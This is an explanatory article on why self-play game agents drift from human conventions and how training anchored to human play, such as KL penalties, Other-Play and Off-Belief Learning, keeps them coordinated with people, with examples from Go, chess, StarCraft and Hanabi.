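# Self-play game agents that drift from human conventions, and training that keeps them close to human play

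## Self-play, human conventions and the distance between two policies

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play with and against copies of itself. It needs a simulator and a score but no human games, and it has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker. It has done less well in games where players gain by cooperating. In these games, a program can play almost perfectly with its copies but badly with people, because the copies have settled on ways of coordinating that people do not use. Researchers have measured this in card games, board games and simulated traffic, and have found a related problem in language models. The main remedy is a penalty that grows as the program's play moves away from a model of human play.

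### Policies, clones and equilibria

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and an agent is a program that acts on a policy. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm raises the probability of the actions that led to more reward. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the other players are copies of the agent. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) points out that, because the copies improve as the agent does, self-play supplies a curriculum from random play to skilled play without anyone designing it.

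Behavioural cloning instead trains a neural network on records of human games. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, and supervised training raises the probability of the move the human made. Training uses no reward, so the resulting clone also learns human mistakes. It adds mistakes of its own as well. Clones play worse than the people they imitate in chess, Go and Diplomacy, according to Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy*.

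In game theory, a best response is the policy that scores highest with a given set of partners or opponents. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by switching alone. When two agents' policies stop changing in self-play, they are at an equilibrium, because training keeps changing any policy that could still gain.

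### Why self-play is safe in two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose self-play has reached an equilibrium in which the agent scores v on average. The opponent is then playing a best response, which in a zero-sum game means keeping the agent's score as low as possible. The agent therefore averages at least v against any opponent, human or machine. This guarantee is the same whichever equilibrium training finds, because all equilibria of such a game have the same value. A policy from one equilibrium also does equally well against a policy from another. These facts go back to the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. If neither seat has an advantage, v is zero and the agent does not lose on average to anyone.

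In rock-paper-scissors, the simplest case, the equilibrium policy plays each move a third of the time and breaks even on average against every opponent, including one who always plays rock. A player who noticed that habit could win every round with paper, so the equilibrium policy guarantees only a minimum average score. This guarantee does not make the agent play like a person, and it strictly applies only to an exact equilibrium. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) proved in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* that their self-play algorithm converges in two-player zero-sum games, but the proof covers a version that stores exact values in a table, not the neural networks they trained.

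The argument requires a game to be both two-player and zero-sum. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives a three-player zero-sum game in which it fails. One player can relax or defend, while each of the other two can attack the other or attack the first. If those two attack each other and the first player relaxes, everyone scores zero and nobody gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if both attack the first player while that player relaxes, that player takes a double loss despite still playing an equilibrium policy. Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances that features heavily in this literature, is also zero-sum but not two-player.

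A human's mistakes help an agent in a zero-sum game but can hurt it in a cooperative one. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate this with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent picks the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 because the human errs. In the cooperative tree, the agent picks the branch that leads to 8 points if its partner chooses correctly, but the human errs and the team gets 1, the worst result on the tree.

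### A game with two conventions

People and agents can fail to coordinate even when both play sensibly, if they have settled on different conventions. The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard analysis of convention in 1969. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, restate his view that a convention is a self-sustaining regularity that resolves a coordination problem among alternatives. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, driving on the right in the United States is a convention. Eating and sleeping are not, even though everyone does them, because they have no alternatives.

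*Convention for One Thought* (2026) reproduces Lewis's focal game, in which two players each choose A or B. Both score 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. This example adds a population of humans who choose A 95% of the time.

Let p be the probability that an agent in self-play chooses A. When the agent plays a copy of itself, choosing A earns p on average and choosing B earns 1 − p. Training therefore pushes p towards 1 when it is above one half and towards 0 when it is below, so the direction of a run depends on its random starting values. An agent that ends up always choosing B scores a perfect 1 with its copies but 0.05 with humans.

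More training does not help. The agent already earns the highest possible reward, and a copy that tried A would earn nothing, so there is no signal to learn from. A bigger network or a longer run would only make the agent surer of B. Bakhtin and colleagues state the general point in their 2022 paper: once cooperation matters, self-play alone guarantees nothing about play with humans, even with infinite computing power and memory. (Language is their clearest case, since agents that invented a code from scratch would hardly arrive at English.)

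MacQueen and Wright use the same matching game to introduce vulnerability, which they define as an agent's score in training minus its lowest score with any newcomer in a specified set. If the humans described above are the only newcomers, an agent that always chooses B has a vulnerability of 0.95, and one that always chooses A has a vulnerability of 0.05. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy has no vulnerability.

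Experiments show the same effect as the toy example. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, trained groups of ten agents to cross a small grid of roads without colliding. Each training run settled on one of two incompatible conventions, driving on the left or driving on the right. Agents scored well with the partners they had trained with and worse with agents from a run that had learned the other convention. Pairing agents from separate runs is now a standard test called cross-play.

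Reasoning about the rules alone can avoid the problem in some games. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) tests this on a game with ten levers, where two players score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settled on one of the nine, scored 1.0 in training, and failed completely with agents from other runs. Two strangers who each guess among the nine score about 0.11 on average. The sensible choice is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that a stranger can also single out, and the paper's proposed method finds it. But in the A/B game the two options are identical except for their labels, so finding out that people choose A requires data about people.

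### Measuring the distance between two policies

To hold an agent near human play, a training algorithm needs a number for how far away it is. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same actions it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) ),

the average, over actions drawn from p, of the logarithm of how much likelier each action is under p than under q. It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

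At the start of training, an agent might choose A and B equally often. The distance from its distribution (0.5, 0.5) to the human one (0.95, 0.05) is then 0.83 nats. The A term contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.95), about −0.32, and the B term contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05), about 1.15. The same calculation for other policies gives the following.

| Policy | Score with a copy | Score with humans | KL divergence to human play (nats) |
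|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Always B | 1.00 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| A or B equally often | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Exact clone of the humans | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0 |

The reward in self-play is the same for "always A" and "always B". The divergence is sixty times larger for B.

KL divergence is not symmetric. It is 0.83 nats from the undecided agent's distribution to the human one, but 0.49 nats from the human distribution to the agent's. The Diplomacy work uses the agent-to-human direction, in which the divergence is large when the agent does things that humans almost never do. Cornelisse and colleagues train their driving agents with the divergence from the human model to the agent, which is large when the agent never does something that humans sometimes do. By that measure even "always A" is infinitely far from human play, since it leaves out the 5% of cases in which people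 choose B.

### Three uses of human data

In human initialisation, developers train a policy to imitate human play, then start self-play from that policy with no further constraint. This works in the A/B game because self-play that begins at 95% A leads to A. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved something similar for a wider class of games, in which the more closely one player follows a convention, the more reason the other has to follow it too. In these games, setting the initial policy to match observed actions never shrinks, and can enlarge, the set of starting points from which repeated best responses lead to the observed convention. There is no such guarantee in larger games. The initial policy influences where training goes but does not keep later policies close to human play, and Diplomacy agents that started from human play still moved away from it.

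Keeping the clone fixed as an anchor policy lets it influence the agent throughout training. The agent maximises its reward minus λ (lambda) times the KL divergence from that anchor, so a higher λ gives human-like play more weight relative to reward. In the A/B game, an undecided agent earns the same reward from either choice, so even a tiny λ makes it favour A. Undoing an established convention takes a larger λ. With λ at 0.1, two agents that always choose B each net 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. If only one switched to A, it would net slightly less than zero, so both stay with B. With λ at 0.5, they each net −0.50 by choosing B, so either would do better by switching to A.

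Constraining policies to match human data can also distort a game by adding equilibria. Lerer and Peysakhovich describe a game in which five players each score a point for every other player who makes the same choice. The game has equilibria where everyone chooses A or everyone chooses B. If one player is forced to always choose A, a new equilibrium appears in which the other four choose B. Their method adds a term to the training objective that rewards matching human actions. In theory, the weight on this term should fade to zero to rule out such cases, but a constant weight caused no visible trouble in their experiments.

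The remaining use of a model of human play is to stand in for the partner during training. Hu and colleagues observe that if developers could predict what people will do, coordinating with them would reduce to learning a best response. The agent itself would not need to play like a human. Carroll and colleagues tested this idea in a simplified version of the cooking video game *Overcooked*, where two players share a kitchen and a score. They cloned human play from about 16 recorded games per kitchen layout, then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to score well with the clone as its partner. With 60 human participants, this agent outscored the self-play agents in three of five layouts and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. The approach depends on how well the clone predicts people, and the advantage shrank in the two layouts where it predicted them poorly. A planning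 agent that relied on the clone also sometimes got stuck in loops when its partner behaved differently from the clone.

### Two measures of drift

Researchers measure drift, the movement of a policy away from human play during training, in two ways. The first is accuracy in predicting human moves, which is how often the policy's most probable action matches the one a person chose in a set of held-out human games. The second is the agent's score when paired with humans or with a human proxy, a model or recording of human play that stands in for people. Bakhtin and colleagues report both for their Diplomacy agents, using about 630 held-out human games for the first and six copies of a human-like program for the second.

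Agents that resemble people more closely often get better results, but not always. In the table above, the exact clone and "always A" are equally accurate, at 95%, because A is the most probable action under both. But the clone earns 0.905 with humans and "always A" earns 0.95, because a person who sometimes slips does best with a partner who doesn't. In driving, the imitation model that Cornelisse and colleagues used as a baseline scored highest of all on statistical resemblance to human traffic, at 0.755 against 0.725 for their own agents, but it caused collisions in 1.6% of test scenarios, against 0.6 to 0.7% for theirs.

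Accuracy can also mislead because it is an average dominated by common situations. Fukushima and Puphal cloned human play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and depend on hints. They measured convention use by how much less often played cards failed than the literal content of the hints would predict. The clone did very well on the most common convention, with a difference of about 60 percentage points. On a rarer convention, where a hint about one card tells the partner to play a different card, the difference was 40 to 60 points for people but not distinguishable from zero in the data for the clone. A clone of an artificial agent, trained in the same way on the same amount of data, kept its source's conventions, so too few games alone do not explain the loss. An agent tested only with the human clone could ignore the rarer convention without scoring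 worse.

Scores are also an imperfect measure of coordination, because other things can raise them. A very skilled agent can lift a team's result while its human partner contributes little, and Carroll and colleagues suspect this of some early successes of mixed human-AI teams in video games. People also adapt to their partners, so a decent score with people may mean only that they adjusted to the agent. In the kitchen experiment, the self-play agents did less badly with real participants than with the human proxy, probably because the participants worked out the agents' habits and adapted to them.

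## Go: from a start in human games to no human data

DeepMind, Google's AI research company, trained strong Go programs both with and without human games, so Go is a good test of what human data adds. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so a program can't search every possibility. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so an equilibrium policy would be safe against any opponent.

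### AlphaGo: a clone, self-play and search

AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional on the full-sized board. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the stages of its training.

AlphaGo's training began with behavioural cloning. A 13-layer network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions played on KGS, an online Go server. It matched the human's move in 57.0% of held-out positions, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier result from another group.

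A second network then started with the clone's weights and improved through self-play. It played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Nothing in this training kept it close to the clone, so human games served only as initialisation. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the clone.

A third network, the value network, learned to estimate who would win from a given position. When trained on human games, it memorised results instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result. The team therefore had the self-play network play itself and trained the value network on 30 million positions, each from a separate game.

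In a match, AlphaGo combined these networks in a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one simulated line at a time. At each position s in the tree, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average evaluation of the lines that included that move, P is the probability that a policy network gives the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. P therefore has the most influence early on, and Q becomes more important as the search tries the move more often. To evaluate a new position, AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate with the result of a rollout, a fast simulated game played to the end. After the search, it played the move it had tried most often.

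The self-play network was the stronger player, but AlphaGo as a whole did better when P came from the clone. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans choose "a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning optimises for the single best one. This conjecture fits the formula, since a move with a P near zero gets few visits and the search gathers little evidence about whether it is good. For judging positions, however, a value network trained on the self-play network's games did better than one based on the clone's, and the final program used human play to propose moves and self-play to evaluate them.

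AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. These two versions are now called AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero: starting from random play

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), removed the human games. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, has one network that outputs both move probabilities p and an estimate v of who will win. It starts with random weights and plays itself, running a tree search before every move. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so its output can serve as the training target. Training minimises

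(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖²,

where z is the result of the game, π(a) is the share of the search's attention that went to move a, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small. The first term improves the prediction of the winner and the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search. The improved network then makes the next round of searches stronger. Human games play no part in this loop.

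After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match. A larger version, trained for 40 days and 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had won 60–0 against top professionals online in January 2017.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), extended the method to other games under the name AlphaZero. In 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. In shogi (Japanese chess), it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion. In Go, it won 61% of its games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

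### How much of the gap came from human data

The programs differed in more than their use of human data, so the match scores alone don't show that human data was a handicap. The ratings below use the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

| Program | Start of training | Handcrafted input features | Rollouts | Networks | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | Yes | Yes | Separate policy and value | 3,739 |
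| AlphaGo Master | Human games | Yes | Yes | Combined | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | Random | No | No | Combined | 5,185 |

Much of the lead over AlphaGo Lee probably came from network design. Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same self-play games. Switching to a residual network, a newer type, added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added about 600 more. Master had both improvements and the same learning algorithm as Zero. But it also kept AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted features and rollouts, so we can't attribute the 327-point gap between Master and Zero to the human start alone.

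A fairer comparison in the same paper holds the network design fixed. The team trained one copy of the three-day network by cloning amateur games from KGS and another by self-play. The clone was better at first, but within 24 hours of training the self-play program was beating it. On a separate set of professional games, the clone predicted 54.3% of moves and the self-play network 49.0%. The larger 40-day network predicted 51.3%. (The paper's text also credits the clone with better predictions of who won these games, but its table gives the self-play network the lower error, 0.177 against 0.207.)

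The gap in move prediction is small for a network trained without human games. Many Go positions have only a few good moves, and strong players, whether human or program, tend to find them. The 40-day network was also closer to professional play than the three-day one, though it was larger as well as trained for longer. An agent that starts from random play has no human habits at first, and it can move towards human play as it improves. But these programs differed most visibly from people in their openings.

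### Openings that self-play found and dropped

Go players study joseki, standard sequences of moves in a corner of the board. AlphaGo Zero found at least five common professional joseki during training. After 10 hours it preferred a weak corner move, and after 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, which is common among professionals. Later it preferred a previously unknown variation. Ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

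In chess, AlphaZero rediscovered a lot of human practice. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) examined the 12 openings that appear more than 100,000 times in an online database of human games. AlphaZero found all 12 and played each frequently at some point in training. In shogi, it often played one of the two most common human openings but rarely played the other, deviating from it on the first move.

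*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) compared AlphaZero's training with five centuries of recorded human games. Early human players nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and later generations widened their choice. AlphaZero instead began with all 20 legal first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down during training. When both sides had advanced their king's pawns, it briefly favoured advancing the queen's pawn as well, then switched to developing a knight, the standard human move.

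The same study found that separate training runs sometimes settled on different openings. In the Ruy Lopez chess opening, Black's traditional third move is a one-square pawn advance on the edge of the board. The main alternative is a knight move called the Berlin defence. Two of four AlphaZero runs gave the pawn move a probability of 89% and 86%, and the other two gave the Berlin 93% and 89%. Chess theorists see no major difference in strength between the two moves. People long thought the Berlin slightly worse, until Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, championed it at the top level.

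Training runs split in a similar way in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic experiment, but there the drivers have to agree on a side of the road. Chess players need no such agreement on a defence, because White needs a good answer to whichever move Black makes. A Black player who chooses the Berlin is not at a disadvantage just because White's training partners preferred the pawn move.

### Why leaving human play cost nothing

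In these games an agent's score depends on the strength of its moves, and the opponent is already trying to lower that score. The agent never needs the other player to understand a move or respond to it in an expected way, whereas a bridge player needs a partner to understand a bid. An unfamiliar move that confuses the opponent can only help. In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move surprised both Lee and the commentators, and it became the best-known example of a strong move that people would not have considered.

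The rules of a game also determine what works, and this limits how far a strong player can move from human play. When McGrath and colleagues fitted a model to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of chess positions from the number of each type of piece on each side, the best-fitting weights were close to the piece values given in chess books. People and AlphaZero had reached similar values separately because both were learning the same game. Self-play has no such reason to match a pure convention, such as which side of the road to drive on.

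### People learning from the programs

In Go and chess, people have closed some of the gap by playing more like the machines. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, used a Go program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Move quality rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals also played more moves not seen in earlier games, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play.

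Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach such knowledge directly. They looked for concepts, represented as directions in the network's internal activations that separate the line of play AlphaZero chose from worse lines it had considered. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero improve, which eliminated 97.6% of candidates. They removed a further 27.1% because patterns in human games described them at least as well as patterns in AlphaZero's own games.

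Four grandmasters, who all hold or have held world championship titles, solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move exposed Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work.

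| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The sample is tiny, the later puzzles may have been easier, and studying the solutions may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with the program. Even so, these players were among the best in the world and needed long study of worked solutions, whereas a partner in a cooperative game would have to learn an agent's habits during play.

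### StarCraft: a penalty that helps exploration

Starting from random play did not work in every game. StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight, with much of the opponent's activity hidden. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) that their agent, AlphaStar, has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. An agent that already fights well with ground units does worse when it first tries aircraft, because it builds and uses them badly. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct steps needed to show that aircraft are worthwhile.

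AlphaStar used human data to overcome this problem. The team cloned play from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, then started reinforcement learning from the clone. Throughout that training, they penalised the agent for the KL divergence between its policy and the clone's, which made the clone an anchor policy. In some games they also rewarded it for following a strategy sampled from human records, such as the order in which a player produced the first 20 buildings and units. They tested each element's contribution in a simplified setting with one map, one match-up and limited training.

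| Use of human data | Elo in the simplified test |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Cloning only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Human initialisation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, plus rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning after human initialisation added only 84 points to the clone's rating. Keeping the penalty throughout training added another 380. The agent trained without human data might have improved with more training, so the test shows how much human data sped up learning, but not how strong an agent could eventually become without it. The full AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players, and the clone alone ranked above 84%.

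Vinyals and colleagues added the penalty so that AlphaStar would keep trying the range of strategies people use and be robust against the play it was likely to meet from them. The penalty was not meant to help it cooperate, since one-on-one StarCraft is zero-sum, like Go. If the AlphaGo developers' conjecture is right, AlphaGo's search benefited from the clone for a reason similar to AlphaStar's, because in both programs human data supplied variety that reinforcement learning tends to remove.

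### Does human data limit AI?

The AlphaGo Zero paper opens by arguing that human expert data is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and that even good data "may impose a ceiling" on systems that learn from it. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, applied this argument to AI in general in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that high-quality human data is running out and cannot contain discoveries people have not yet made. In their view, future agents should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards that come from measurable effects in the world. They reason that an agent that depends on people's advance judgement of its actions cannot find good strategies that those people undervalue. Their examples include AlphaZero's new strategies in chess and Go.

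The Go results support the claim about imitation, since self-play overtook cloning within a day with the same network design. But the results do not show that a human start limits later progress. AlphaGo Master began with human games and still beat top professionals 60–0. It may have ended up weaker than Zero because of its human start, its handcrafted features or its rollouts, and the published matches do not show which. In StarCraft, agents trained with human data did far better than agents trained without it on the same training budget.

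Board games also suit this kind of learning unusually well. AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules, so it could simulate any line of play, score every finished game correctly and play millions of them. Silver and Sutton accept that real problems are more open-ended and have less clear rewards, and they expect agents to learn from interaction with people as well as from simulations. Interaction with people is especially important for coordination. In the A/B game, an agent could learn which option people choose by playing a few rounds with them.

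## Hanabi: self-play agents that people could not follow

In the card game Hanabi, players share one score and rely on their teammates to understand their moves. An unusual move can therefore confuse a teammate, rather than an opponent as it would in Go. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a benchmark for AI research and introduced a free simulator. The game has since become a standard test of whether agents can cooperate with strangers.

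### The rules and the shortage of hints

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so players see their partner's cards but not their own. Together they try to build a stack in each colour, from 1 up to 5. Each card they add to a stack scores a point, for a maximum of 25.

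On each turn, a player must play a card, discard a card or give a hint. If a played card is not the next one in its colour, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives. A player gives a hint by naming a colour or a rank and pointing out every matching card in the partner's hand, which uses one of the team's eight hint tokens. Discarding a card or completing a colour recovers a token. The game ends when the team finishes all five stacks or loses its third life, or when the deck runs out and each player has taken one more turn. Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores zero, but some researchers let it keep its points.

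A two-player team can give at most 29 hints: 8 from the initial tokens, up to 17 from discards and 4 from completed colours. To identify a card fully, a player must know both its colour and its rank. A hint can cover several cards at once, but 29 hints are too few to identify all 25 cards the team wants to play.

People infer more than a hint states by asking why their partner chose it. Suppose nobody has played a red card yet, and a player learns that one of their cards is red. It could be any red card, but the partner had little reason to mention it unless it was playable, so it is probably the red 1. Bard and colleagues observe that even beginners reason this way in their first game.

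Experienced players also use more complex moves such as the "finesse", which needs at least three players. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo take turns in that order, the white stack has reached 1 and the red stack is empty. Ann tells Cleo that one of her cards is a 2. Cleo will probably assume it is the white 2 and play it. Ben can see that it is the red 2, which can't be played until the red 1 has been. The hint makes sense only if Ann expects Ben to play the red 1 first, so Ben concludes that he holds it, probably as his newest card, and plays it. Cleo can then play her red 2, so one hint gets two cards played.

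### One hint with two meanings

Self-play agents also learn to give hints extra meanings, which can be arbitrary. When Hu and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs, one agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

Each agent can use its code successfully with copies of itself. In the mixed pair, a hint that means "discard this card" in one agent's code leads its partner to play a different card, which may lose them a life. Neither meaning is related to the colour of the cards, so a person who knows the rules could not work out either from the hint.

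Such codes are as hard to unlearn as the choice of B in the A/B game. Bard and colleagues add that a signal's value depends on all the other situations in which the player would use it, so trying a new meaning for one turn can give a misleading idea of its worth.

Bard and colleagues measured the effect with the ten best agents from independent runs of one learning algorithm. All ten scored 20 or more when playing with copies of themselves. When they were paired with each other, their scores fell sharply, in some cases almost to zero. Agents with similar final scores had learned quite different conventions. One used colour hints to show that its partner's fourth card was safe to discard, while another used different colours to show which card to play.

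A second algorithm, Rainbow, learned nearly the same strategy in every run, mostly hinting ranks to show that the newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suspect this was partly because Rainbow remembered only the last action, which limited the codes it could learn. Rainbow also scored lower when playing with copies of itself, reaching 20.6 compared with 22.7 for the other algorithm's best agent.

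### Other-Play: scrambling the labels

Hu and colleagues designed Other-Play to stop agents from giving arbitrary meanings to interchangeable labels. The developer first lists the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. In Hanabi, the five colours can be ordered in 120 ways without changing the game.

Ordinary self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the average score of two policies that train together. Other-Play instead maximises the average of

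J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all relabellings φ. In practice, each agent sees the colours in its own random order in every training game. One agent's white might be its partner's red in one game and its partner's blue in the next, so a rule such as "white means discard your first card" stops working. The literal content of a hint survives, because the relabelling applies equally to the cards, the stacks and the hints.

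Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents of each type below, with different random seeds and network designs. Some agents were also trained to predict whether each of their own cards was playable or safe to discard, a side task that encourages an agent to rely on the information it has about its cards.

| Training | Score with a copy | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play and card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
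| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents' scores when playing with copies of themselves barely differ, so these scores don't reveal the failures in cross-play. Other-Play still allows some arbitrary codes. The worst partner among the agents trained with Other-Play alone used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Relabelling the colours doesn't disrupt this code because the code treats all colours alike.

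### The test with people

Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent, and the researchers told them nothing about either agent. Two people played each deck, each with a different agent, and the order of the agents alternated between participants.

The self-play agent scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents from runs that differed only in their random seed. With people it averaged 9.15. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 with people, beating the self-play agent's score on 15 of the 20 decks and tying it on two. Teams lost all three lives in 85% of games with the self-play agent and 45% with the Other-Play agent. These teams kept the points they had scored, so both agents' averages with people would have been much lower under the published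 rules.

The drop from 20.99 to 9.15 in Hu and colleagues' results shows that an agent can do well in cross-play and still play badly with people. Agents that share an algorithm and a network design can develop similar habits that a person would not recognise. Hu and colleagues describe cross-play as an easy-to-run proxy for coordination with people, and argue that agents that fail it are unlikely to succeed with humans.

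The experiment was small, with a standard error of about 1.2 points on each average. It tested only one agent of each type and included no human pairs for comparison. People also had only a single game to learn an agent's habits. An earlier hand-coded agent, designed to play well with people, had averaged around 15 points with them, so Other-Play roughly matched an existing approach.

### Off-Belief Learning: starting from literal meaning

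A player can learn more from a hint than its literal content by considering which hands would have led the partner to give it. In self-play, this inference depends on a policy that training is still changing. If copies of the agent happen to hint white slightly more often when their partner's first card is useless, discarding that card after a white hint starts to help. That gives them more reason to hint white in those situations, and the chance pattern becomes a convention.

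Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, break this loop by fixing how agents interpret the past. An agent learns a new policy π₁ while assuming that a fixed policy π₀ chose all earlier actions. It also assumes that everyone will follow π₁ from now on. The value it assigns to a situation is

V(τ) = E[ V₁(h) ], with h drawn from B₀(τ),

where τ is everything the player has seen and h is a possible full history of the game, including the hidden cards. B₀(τ) gives the probability of each history if everyone had followed π₀ so far, and V₁(h) is the average score if everyone follows π₁ from that point.

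At the first level, π₀ acts at random. A random player's hint that a card is green shows only that the card is green, so the agent takes hints literally. It still learns to give useful hints, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on their literal content.

With B₀ fixed, the value of each decision depends only on later decisions. Working backwards from the end of the game therefore gives a single policy, which separate training runs should all find. The proof applies to turn-based games. In a game of one simultaneous choice, such as the A/B game, Off-Belief Learning is identical to self-play and could settle on either option.

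A small game in the same paper shows the tradeoff. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob, who can't see it, must guess. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light at no charge, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game and earn 1 point. Self-play agents used the light and earned 10 points with their training partners. But "on" meant dog in some training runs and cat in others, so about half of all pairings across runs lost 10 points. Off-Belief agents removed the barrier and earned 5 points in every pairing, half the best possible score, because they avoided relying on a meaning for the light that they had no way to agree on.

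Higher levels bring back some inference. Level 2 uses the level 1 policy as its π₀, so a level 2 agent assumes that its partner's past hints were meant to share useful facts. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner knows a reason against it. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way, so the meanings at each level still derive from the rules of the game.

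Hu and colleagues tested four levels in Hanabi. To stand in for human players, they used a model trained to imitate play in games from an online board game site.

| Agent | Score with a copy | Cross-play score | Score with the human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
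| Off-Belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

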